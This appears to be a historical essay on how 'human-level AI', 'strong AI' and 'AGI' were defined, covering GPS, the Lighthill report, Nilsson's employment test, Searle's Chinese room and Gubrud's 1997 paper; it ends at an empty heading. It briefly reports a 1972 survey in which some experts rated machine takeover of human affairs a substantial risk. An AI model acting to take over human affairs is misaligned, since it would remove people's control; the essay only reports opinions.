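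(0, 0) → (5, 0) → (0, 5) → (5, 5) → (2, 8)

The solution is to fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, refill it, and pour until the large jug is full. A program written only for jug puzzles could find this plan by arithmetic. Since 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, filling the small jug twice and the large one once must leave two gallons. GPS could not use this shortcut because its method had to work on eleven kinds of task, so it could use only what they had in common.

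This generality made GPS much less powerful, as its results on integrals show. James Slagle's program SAINT, which only did integration, had solved 52 of the 54 problems it attempted from MIT's first-year calculus examinations, whereas GPS solved a couple of simple ones. Earl Sacerdoti, who worked on automatic planning, later applied Newell's term "weak methods" to strategies like those GPS used. He considered them general and easy to analyse, but insufficient for any significantly complex problem.

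The experiment may have measured Ernst and Newell's generality as well as the program's. A schoolchild can read the jug puzzle in English and work out what the moves are. Ernst and Newell had to do that part for GPS, separately for each of the eleven tasks, and it is often the hardest part of solving a problem.

### "Adult human level"

The first known survey of experts on when human-level AI would arrive took place in 1972. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. For one question, they estimated how many years it would take to develop a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The published account does not specify any tasks, so each respondent presumably had to imagine a range of abilities.

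| Years from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The percentages come from Muehlhauser and add up to 101 because of rounding. *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says that almost all the respondents expected it to take more than twenty years. That does not fit the first row, unless most of the 27 percent chose exactly twenty years and AI Impacts did not count them as expecting it sooner. Either way, the middle respondent chose a date between 1992 and 2022, which was not a reckless forecast. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the median was further away than in almost all of the later surveys.

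The respondents also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war and now led a laboratory in Edinburgh, had a more precise standard of his own. He thought that a program should count as artificial intelligence only if it could do most of these things:

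- form an internal representation of its surroundings
- use the representation to plan
- look for specific information while carrying out a plan, and change course accordingly
- recover when a plan fails
- cope with complex and ill-structured surroundings
- accept new goals and work out its own approach to them
- learn from past successes and failures

Michie applied the list to the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back. He called its software a masterpiece, but gave it a significant mark only for the third item. Engineers had written a routine for every probable situation, and a few equations described everything in the computer's world. He considered it much harder to go down to the tobacconist's and back, because somebody may have blocked the stairs or locked the front door, it may be raining, and there are other people about. He thought people overlook this difficulty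 because every adult is highly skilled at walking about and handling things but has never been told so. For Michie, then, a machine could show generality in a single errand if it was unpredictable enough.

### Lighthill's three categories

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for money for AI, and asked an outsider for his opinion. Sir James Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew on two months of reading and correspondence. He was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, known for his work on the flow of fluids. He sorted the research into three categories:

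- A, for advanced automation: replacing people for specific purposes, such as reading handwriting or identifying chemical compounds.
- B, for building robots: programs and devices that imitate a range of human functions without doing a useful job. Lighthill also called this the "bridge" between the other two.
- C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system: models to compare with data from biology and psychology.

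Lighthill's category A corresponds to narrow capability, and category C to human-like processes. Research that pursued broad abilities for their own sake belonged in category B. Lighthill thought work in B had to be justified by what it contributed to A and C, and he judged that it had contributed little.

Lighthill found that programs throughout A and B succeeded only when their programmers had put in a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one kind of problem. Programs meant for any kind of problem ran into the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far faster than the amount of knowledge. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, but he gave most of the credit to the people who had devised their rules for judging positions. A general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal" of AI, seemed to him "as remote as ever".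 He reported a consensus that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge.

McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main subject, which he described as the structure of information and of problem solving, independent of applications and of how people or animals solve problems. He thought that how a problem gets solved depends more on the problem than on the solver. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If so, one can study general intelligence without studying people, and Lighthill was wrong to treat usefulness and biology as the only options.

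McCarthy also responded to Lighthill's point that conventional engineering, without any AI, could land an airliner with less than one chance in ten million of failure. McCarthy agreed that nobody should use AI for that, since radio signals give the aircraft's exact position and the runway is clear. But he said AI would be needed to land on an unmarked dirt strip that the system first had to find and tell apart from the roads, and that might have cows on it. The airliner's system was better than a human pilot in the one situation its designers had arranged for it, and Michie's example of the errand to the tobacconist's illustrates the same limit.

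McCarthy, however, mostly agreed with Lighthill about the record of general programs. He wrote that somebody in AI occasionally thinks of a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once it has the necessary knowledge. He gave GPS as an example and said that belief in it had led to published predictions that proved wrong. He expected one such scheme to prove adequate eventually, but asked the inventors to express their hopes more cautiously. He had himself bet £250 that chess programs would improve enough by 1978, a bet he later lost.

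McCarthy had the better argument about what AI was, but Lighthill was right about what it had achieved, and his estimate for the twentieth century held up. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used Lighthill's report to justify ending its support for AI research in all but two universities.

### The case for narrow knowledge

Researchers had started to draw a similar conclusion themselves. Newell describes two shifts that began around 1965. Critics complained that AI programs could each do one difficult thing but had no common sense, so some researchers turned to small puzzles about everyday reasoning, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas. Others came to believe that intelligence depended more on large amounts of specific knowledge than on clever search. By the late 1970s this second group had become much more prominent through its work on what it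 called expert systems.

Lighthill and McCarthy both admired one of the earliest, Heuristic DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules. A chemist may know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they fit together, and the number of possible arrangements is often enormous. Michie gives the number for di-n-decyl ether as 11,428,365. DENDRAL used chemical knowledge and a mass spectrum, which records the fragments that a compound breaks into, to reduce this to 22,366. When a second instrument supplied the number of methyl groups, only one arrangement remained. On certain classes of compound, DENDRAL did better than chemists with doctorates. Its knowledge was no use for the missionaries or jugs puzzles, but the chemists who used it didn't need it to solve them.

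Companies found the argument convincing. A system called R1 checked and completed computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was about narrow systems like R1 and hardly at all about human-level AI. He cites a collection of forecasts with only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

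McCarthy thought that narrowness would limit even systems built for narrow tasks. In 1984 he discussed MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera, it would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but none about what happens to a patient during those two weeks. It could still be valuable without common sense, because a doctor who treated its advice as one opinion among several would supply the missing knowledge and avoid this mistake.

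### "Human-level AI"

In the 1990s some older researchers wanted AI to aim for breadth again. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, complained in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that AI had begun with the aim of general problem-solving ability but had moved to "performance programs", which were competent only in limited areas. He thought another change was beginning, towards programs of "general, humanlike competence". By "humanlike" he meant the range of what people can do, and he did not require the program to work as they do. He proposed that a general program should use the specialised ones as tools, much as a person uses a calculator, so the narrow work of the previous twenty years would not be wasted.

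The following year, McCarthy gave a talk called "From Here to Human-Level AI". The term "human-level AI" let researchers of this generation distinguish their goal from the rest of the field, which now included R1 and its successors. It specifies a level of ability but not a range of abilities, so researchers who used it had to choose the range themselves.

McCarthy required common sense, as he had in 1958, but he now explained it better. A human-level machine had to cope with what he called the common-sense informatic situation, in which the known facts are incomplete and any further fact might turn out to matter. In a bounded situation, such as a chess problem, somebody has already decided which facts are relevant.

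McCarthy often returned to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which GPS had solved once Ernst and Newell had prepared it. He pointed out that a person who knows the puzzle can also handle an added sentence saying that there is a bridge upstream, that only one of the cannibals can row, or that the biggest one fills the boat by himself. For most programs, a programmer would have to describe the puzzle again from the start. McCarthy called the ability to absorb such changes *elaboration tolerance*. It makes common sense at least partly testable, because one can add sentences and count how many the system can use without a programmer's help. But the test doesn't produce a total, because nobody can list all the sentences that might be added.

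### The employment test

In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and one can measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample of jobs he took from an American database, including proofreader, roofer's helper, geographer, dishwasher, tour guide, and marriage and family counsellor. In lecture slides from 2008, Nilsson presented both his test and Turing's as ways to know whether a computer was intelligent.

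Nilsson expected colleagues to object that this test was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. No single person does all of them, though. A good geographer may do badly as a roofer's helper, and each job has its own standard, set by the people who do it for a living. The test therefore compares machines with an entire workforce. Nilsson wrote of "programs" in the plural, so a thousand narrow systems could pass it together, although he wanted a single system that could learn any of the jobs. He suggested giving that system a limited set of built-in abilities and then educating it, which is close to Turing's child machine.

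To see how the scoring would work, suppose a town has 1,000 workers and five kinds of job, each made up of ten equally important tasks.

| Job | Workers | Tasks a machine can do acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Financial examiner | 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Receptionist | 180 | 8 of 10 |
| Home health aide | 300 | 3 of 10 |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 400 | 2 of 10 |

Machines can do two of the town's five jobs completely, so the score by jobs is 40 percent. Only 120 people work in those two jobs, so the score by workers is 12 percent. Machines can do 33 of the 50 tasks, so the score by tasks is 66 percent. If the town's statisticians list bank examiners and insurance examiners separately, the same machines can do three jobs out of six, and the score by jobs rises to 50 percent.

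Nilsson did not say in the proposal how high the fraction had to be. In an interview a few years later, he took human-level AI to mean doing about 80 percent of jobs at least as well as people do them, and estimated a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2050.

### Intelligence or the economy?

"Dishwasher" is an awkward item on Nilsson's list because a machine of that name already exists. It cleans plates by spraying them with hot water in a closed box, which requires no intelligence, and people still have to do the scraping and stacking. Engineers often automate work by changing it until a simple machine can do it. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* similarly warns that because new technology changes how people organise work, a machine's ability to match humans on human tests may not predict whether it will replace them. A job can disappear even if no machine learns to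 do it, as the lift operator's did when passengers began pressing the buttons themselves.

A different problem is whether a low price can make up for lower quality. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If that counts as human-level, so might any product that buyers prefer to a person's work, including many that nobody would call intelligent. If it doesn't, machines could replace all human workers without reaching human level. Nilsson's word "acceptably" suggests that the haircuts should count.

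People may also go on doing a job that machines can do. Customers may want a human priest or cellist, or the law may require a human notary. And as Simon's forecast implied, employers with a limited number of machines will use them where the machines have the greatest advantage. The Foresight Institute suggests building robots whose strengths differ from ours, so that people would still have something worth trading after the robots had become better at everything.

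These cases matter less if the test is what machines could do rather than what they are doing. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes Nilsson making this change, from jobs that machines have taken over to jobs that they have the potential to take over. The revised test comes much closer to measuring ability. But it requires someone to judge which jobs machines could take, rather than count the jobs they have taken, and the people most qualified to judge may be the ones who built the machines.

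Even the revised test takes its list of jobs from the economy, so it leaves out unpaid work such as bringing up one's own children. The list also changes as machines improve, because employers stop advertising the jobs that machines have taken and advertise new ones that machines probably can't do yet. If the examiner updates the list every year, the score might never rise much. The examiner could fix the list at a particular date, such as 2005, but a high score would then show only that machines had mastered the work of 2005. The employment test still has a great advantage over "general intelligent action" because a machine can clearly fail it. OpenAI later adopted a similar standard when it defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

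### Tasks and occupations in recent surveys

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that people think about tasks and jobs differently. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when this would be true of every occupation. They told both groups to consider only what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

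| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second row should therefore show the same dates as the first row, or earlier ones. Instead, its date for a 50 percent chance is 69 years later. A similar survey in 2016 found a gap of 77 years, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

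The order of the questions may explain some of it. Before the researchers estimated a date for all occupations, they considered a few particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon's day probably brings to mind difficulties that the words "every task" do not. People may also think of a task as having clear instructions and a clear end, like GPS's puzzles, and of a job as including whatever happens to come up, like Michie's errand. If so, the researchers who answered about tasks were imagining a narrower machine, although their question was worded at least as broadly.

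The answers are not very stable either. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50 percent date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

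## What did "strong AI" mean, and how did the meaning shift?

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a view he wanted to refute. He was asking whether machines could understand, whereas Nilsson's employment test and the surveys of AI researchers concern only what machines can do. Many people now use "strong AI" instead for a machine with the full range of human abilities.

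### Searle's distinction

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, asked what computer simulations of human thought can tell us about the mind. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets psychologists state their theories precisely and test them. According to strong AI, it is more than a tool. Searle took strong AI to make two claims:

- A suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states.
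- Its program explains how people understand them.

Searle had no objection to weak AI, at least in that paper. He used the term for a method in psychology, and it fits what researchers do when they match ACT-R to the time people take to recall a fact. An engineer who doesn't care how people think need not hold either the strong or the weak view. Wang's theorem prover and R1, the system that checked computer orders, therefore fall outside Searle's distinction, although many later writers would call both weak AI.

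Searle's immediate target was a set of cognitive simulation programs that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson worked on at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but people answer that he did not. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they had a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in a restaurant.

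Searle said in a note that he did not mean Schank himself was committed to strong AI. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Schank writing in 1978 that one of these programs "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge". Simon had gone further, declaring that machines that think, learn and create already existed and, according to Wikipedia's *Chinese room*, that he and his colleagues had solved the mind–body problem. So strong AI had supporters, and Searle said his argument would apply to any program, not only Schank's.

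### The Chinese room

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape. Then they send in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The English rules are the program. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and they cannot tell from his answers that he understands only the English.

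Turing had used a similar arrangement in 1948, when a person followed his chess rules with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another forerunner, a 1961 Russian story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese without any of them noticing. Searle needed only one person, so he could ask what it would be like to be the computer.

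His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there could be a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program himself, by following its rules in the room.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

Searle explained the result by saying that a program has syntax (rules about the form of symbols) but no semantics (a connection between the symbols and what they stand for). It therefore lacks *intentionality*, the property of being about something, which a belief about hamburgers has and a squiggle by itself does not. He thought the brain produces intentionality through its physical and chemical properties, and that a program could not produce it, just as a simulated rainstorm could not make us wet. He considered the brain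 a machine that thinks, and he thought an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers.

The argument is weaker against the claim that programs explain human understanding. If a program can run without understanding, it cannot be the full explanation, but it might still be part of one. Searle conceded that this was an empirical possibility, though he said nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it. Evidence for it would have to come from experiments on people, like those modellers use to test ACT-R, not from a thought experiment.

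### Three replies

The journal printed Searle's paper with 27 commentaries, and philosophers have debated the argument ever since. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes was defining cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it. Searle had already heard most of the main objections while giving talks, and he answered six of them in the paper. Of these, the systems, robot and brain-simulator replies matter most here.

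According to the systems reply, the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, stored symbols and scratch paper does. The man is only one part of it, as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not know that the story was about a hamburger. Searle also objected that his critics credited the system with understanding only because it gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers are enough.

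Critics responded that the man might then have a second mind in his head. Minsky suggested something like this in 1980, as did Sloman and Croucher, and the philosopher David Cole later developed the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If somebody asked the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao, the answers would express the memories and opinions of someone other than Searle, whom the program had created if it had created anyone. A supporter of strong AI can therefore claim that running the program produces a mind that understands Chinese, instead of claiming that whatever runs the program understands it. Searle's own ignorance of Chinese does not refute this version. The reply defeats his argument as a proof, but it does not show that the second mind exists or give independent evidence for strong AI. The physicist Roger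 Penrose finds it very implausible that a person following rules could bring a separate understanding into being without noticing.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and movable arms, so that its symbols have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing on symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world. That would not show that every link is wrong, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right one was.

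Searle pointed out that anyone who gives the robot reply concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding, and so has abandoned strong AI as he defined it. They may still be right that a robot with a suitable program would understand Chinese, and an engineer would probably care more about that than about Searle's definition.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle found this an odd proposal from a supporter of strong AI, since the attraction of the view was that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the computer with a system of water pipes, in which the man turns a valve for each firing. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes, nor the two together, would understand Chinese, because they would copy the pattern of firings but not the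 brain's power to produce mental states.

In this version the conclusion depends less on the man's ignorance than on a feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that the same reasoning would count against brains, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals, which are meaningless in themselves. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised another objection. If surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips that did exactly the same job, then on Searle's view you would probably keep talking as you do now, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it.

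The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the Chinese room to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. A person running a modern program by hand would also be very slow. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic for each word or piece of a word, so a person doing one step a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce one. People's intuitions about whether such a room understands anything are probably unreliable.

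That is a reason to distrust Searle's intuition, but not to adopt the opposite one. He also could not say which of the brain's causal powers matter. He allowed that Martians might have them with a very different chemistry, and called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. No one can check whether a computer lacks these powers until someone identifies them.

### Minds without ability, and ability without minds

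None of these exchanges concerned how capable a machine can be. Searle considered a robot whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's, with a computer in its head that simulated a whole human brain. He agreed that people would naturally suppose it had a mind, but thought that once they learned its behaviour came from a program, they should regard it as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". This robot could pass Turing's test and Nilsson's and still not be an example of strong AI. Clerk, the imaginary machine that drafts letters and translates contracts, would also fail Searle's standard if it understood none of these documents, even if every client was satisfied.

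A program could also meet Searle's standard with hardly any abilities. If a computer understood the story about the burnt hamburger as people do, simply because it was running one of Schank's programs, strong AI would be true of it even if it could not play noughts and crosses or follow a story about a dentist. McCarthy had gone further in 1979, when he wrote that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that a theory that gives beliefs to "the hunk of metal on the wall" cannot explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. McCarthy did not mean that thermostats were clever. He and Searle disagreed over what counts as a belief, so a more capable thermostat would not have settled the dispute.

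Several of Searle's critics asked how he knew that other people understood Chinese, if not from their behaviour. He answered that the problem was what he was attributing to people when he said they understood, not how he knew they did. This is a reasonable answer about the meaning of "understand", but it makes strong AI in his sense very hard to test, because good behaviour could persuade him only as long as he did not know a program was producing it.

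In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished between external and internal objections to AI. External objections are reasons to think that computers could never behave as people do. Internal objections are reasons to think that computers would lack minds even if they behaved that way. Dreyfus made an external objection in 1965 when he listed things that digital computers would never do, many of which machines have since done. Such achievements can't refute Searle's objection, which was internal, because he assumed perfect performance from the start.

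### Simulated and synthetic diamonds

In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the goal of AI was "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense", which is as ambitious as the first half of Searle's strong AI. He thought "artificial" was a misleading word for this because it can mean either fake or man-made. A simulated diamond is glass or another material that looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. Haugeland suggested that researchers were after *synthetic intelligence*, meaning real intelligence made by people.

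Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, uses nearly the same comparison. The comparison makes the disagreement clear but cannot resolve it. Jewellers can tell a synthetic diamond from a simulated one because everybody agrees that a diamond is carbon with a particular crystal structure, but there is no such agreement about intelligence. Under a capability definition, a machine that does the work already has real intelligence, whereas Searle would ask whether it had the causal powers of a brain.

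The philosopher Daniel Dennett had pointed out in 1978 that only some imitations are fakes. A chemically perfect imitation of Château Latour is still a fake, but vodka is vodka whoever makes it. Rapaport observes that a computer that composes music in the style of Bach does not merely simulate composing, and that one running an arithmetic program really does arithmetic. If understanding is like arithmetic, a good enough simulation of it would be understanding, but if it is like rain, the simulation would leave something out. Searle would not have accepted even the arithmetic without qualification, because he held that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that the symbol means four, although this makes no difference to someone who only needs the right answer.

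Haugeland's other term, "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" or *GOFAI*, has lasted better. He used it for research based on the claims that people deal with things intelligently because they can reason about them, often unconsciously, and that this reasoning consists of automatically manipulating symbols inside the head. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis's interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he describes GOFAI as the first serious attempt to build machines with the general and flexible intelligence of ordinary people. It was "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s many younger researchers were turning to neural networks. People now often apply the label to any program with hand-written rules, but Haugeland's narrower definition would exclude DENDRAL, which was meant only for chemistry.

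McCarthy thought Haugeland had misdescribed the field. In *Review of John Haugland's [sic] "Artificial Intelligence"* (1986), he objected that GOFAI rested on the theory that computers could produce intelligent *behaviour*, not on the theory that intelligence is computation. He left the question of how far human intelligence was digital to psychologists and physiologists, and mentioned that hormones might affect human thought in a way that was not digital. McCarthy was defending a capability definition of AI against the process definition that Haugeland had attributed to the field. Each was right about some of the founders. Newell and Simon held that people think by manipulating symbols, but McCarthy had never needed that assumption.

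Haugeland also thought that Searle had missed the point. He agreed that the man in the room, who plays the role of the processor, would not understand Chinese, but said that nobody had expected the processor to. In his view, GOFAI had failed for practical reasons. A program that had to translate "The box was in the pen" could store the sizes of boxes, fountain pens and playpens, but it had no good way to work out that size was relevant. This objection concerns what the programs could do, whereas Searle's argument would apply equally to programs that worked perfectly.

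### From "weak" to "narrow"

The meaning of "weak AI" changed before the meaning of "strong AI" did. Russell and Norvig's textbook presents weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that such machines would really be thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* likewise connects weak AI with simulated thought. These definitions are close to Searle's, but they change weak AI from a method for studying people into a claim about what machines can do. If "weak AI" was about performance, readers could easily suppose that "strong AI" meant better performance.

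Philosophers mostly kept Searle's sense of "strong AI" in the 1990s, though they put more emphasis on consciousness. Chalmers used the term as a chapter title for the thesis that running the right program is enough for a mind, and Penrose attacked much the same thesis in two books. Meanwhile, writers on the future of technology were using "strong" to describe levels of ability. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge did so in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes unpredictable, though he was not defining strong AI. He called a human-like mind that merely ran very fast weakly superhuman, and used "strong superhumanity" for something more. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would arrive at any human insight.

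A list of frequently asked questions for the internet discussion group comp.ai, which circulated around the end of the decade, combined the two senses. It defined strong AI as the bold claim that computers can be made to think at a level at least equal to humans. Weak AI was the claim that some "thinking-like" features could make computers more useful tools, with examples including expert systems and speech recognition. Searle had also called the computer a tool, but he meant one for studying the mind. It is hard to say who first used "strong AI" purely for ability, because a phrase such as "think as well as people" fits either sense.

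In August 2005, *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quoted a *Forbes* essay in which Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. He defined "narrow" AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and said that it already routed e-mails, diagnosed heart disease and landed aeroplanes. Kurzweil (2005) brought this usage to a large readership the following month in *The Singularity Is Near*.

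Kurzweil understood Searle's argument, which he had discussed in print three years earlier, but he saw no gap between the two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that a system that displayed the capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". On that view, any machine with the full range of human abilities would also have a mind, so one term can cover both, whereas someone who thinks a machine could have the abilities without the understanding needs two terms.

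He had also replaced the other half of Searle's contrast, "weak" AI, with "narrow" AI. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its one task, as Deep Blue was at chess, so its performance need not be weak. Searle's weak AI was a position in the philosophy of psychology, not a type of machine. Many writers nevertheless treat "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms, and so apply Searle's term to products such as speech-recognition software.

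Like "human-level AI", the new sense of "strong AI" gave people who wanted to build a machine of broad ability a name for their goal. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise "artificial general intelligence", rejected "strong AI" partly because Searle had already given it a different meaning. Russell and Norvig report in their fourth edition (2020) that "strong AI" came to refer to human-level or general AI over time, but they still attribute to Searle the "as if" version of weak AI, which differs from his 1980 definition.

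### Both meanings at once

An engineer who predicts strong AI within ten years and a philosopher who says no program could ever produce it may both be right, if the engineer means a machine that can do any job and the philosopher means one that understands what it is doing. Confusing these two meanings is a mistake, but it is a worse one to cite Searle's Chinese room as evidence that a computer will never be able to translate a novel or practise law, because his argument assumes that the room's Chinese is already flawless.

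Reference works have tried to distinguish the meanings. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* warned against confusing the weak-AI hypothesis with the distinction between general and narrow AI. The warning concerned AI systems modelled on the human mind, which people often assume are attempts at strong AI. Researchers can use such a system to study the mind without supposing that the system has a mind, which was Searle's original idea of weak AI.

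Academic papers published in 2025 still differ on what "strong AI" means. *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado* (2025), a Brazilian philosophy article, applies Searle's question about strong AI to large language models such as ChatGPT and uses the term as he did. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, call AGI "fundamentally different from Strong AI". For them, AGI requires broad cognitive abilities, while strong AI must also have real mental states, including emotions, morality and self-awareness. This is close to Searle's sense, but they also expect strong AI to be very powerful, which he never required.

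*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word "AGI" falsely suggests that researchers agree on what they are trying to build, and says that people dispute the meaning of "strong AI" in a similar way. Its table of definitions of AGI and related concepts supports this rather well, since it includes both Searle's strong AI and OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The table also quotes a 2015 book by Andrew Smart, who starts from autonomy and superior memory and calculation, and concludes that a strong AI system would have to be conscious.

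Two hypothetical machines illustrate the differences. One can do every job that people do but has no mind. The other's program makes it really understand restaurant stories, as people do, but it can do nothing else.

| Whose "strong AI" | What it requires | Does every job, no mind | Understands only restaurant stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | A mind that results from running a program, which also explains human thinking | No | Yes |
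| Kurzweil | The full range of human intelligence | Yes, though he would doubt that it had no mind | No |
| Smart | Autonomy, superior abilities and consciousness | No | No |
| Mumuni and Mumuni | Very powerful abilities and real mental states | No | No |

Of the four definitions, only Kurzweil's is based on capability. A machine could satisfy it simply by doing well enough on a wide enough range of tasks.

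## Where did the term "artificial general intelligence" come from, and why did it spread?

People had twice coined "artificial general intelligence" as another name for a machine of broad ability before Kurzweil brought his sense of "strong AI" to a large readership in 2005. The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper about future wars.

### Gubrud's replacement for the brain

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a Foresight Institute conference. The paper is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Gubrud supposed that an assembler might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started building weapons fifteen minutes after its rival would have roughly half as many, and one that started an hour late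 would have roughly a sixteenth as many. He feared that evenly matched countries would feel pressure to start building first, and perhaps to strike first.

He brought in AI because he thought people, more than materials or technology, limited the scale of industry and war. They get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars". If machines replaced them, a government could order its whole war machine into action without delay or refusal. A factory that needs no people can also, in principle, build another, so AI might lead to the same kind of arms race even if nobody made an assembler.

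For this argument Gubrud needed a name for a machine that could take over from the human brain in general. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that meet three conditions:

- They "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".
- They can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge".
- People can use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

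The condition about complexity concerns a machine's internal structure and is hardly necessary to the argument, since a simple program that could plan a battle would be just as dangerous. General knowledge matters more because it would let one system move between jobs, much as McCarthy had wanted his Advice Taker to use any fact it was told. The condition about use matters most. Gubrud wrote that the test is whether the systems can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and analysing intelligence data. He was therefore comparing them with the people who would otherwise do the job, though he did not say how good those people had to be. The range of tasks is very wide, but it excludes any with no industrial or military use.

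Gubrud added that engineers might model such systems on the human brain but did not have to, and that the systems did not need to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work did not strictly require. Apart from its mention of complexity, the first known definition of AGI is therefore based on capability. Gubrud thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people from the start, because it would never need rest and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through a twenty-year education.

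He did not present the phrase as new. In the same paper he also used "advanced artificial intelligence" and "human-equivalent AI", apparently to mean much the same thing. There is no sign that anybody adopted the phrase from him.

### A book without a title

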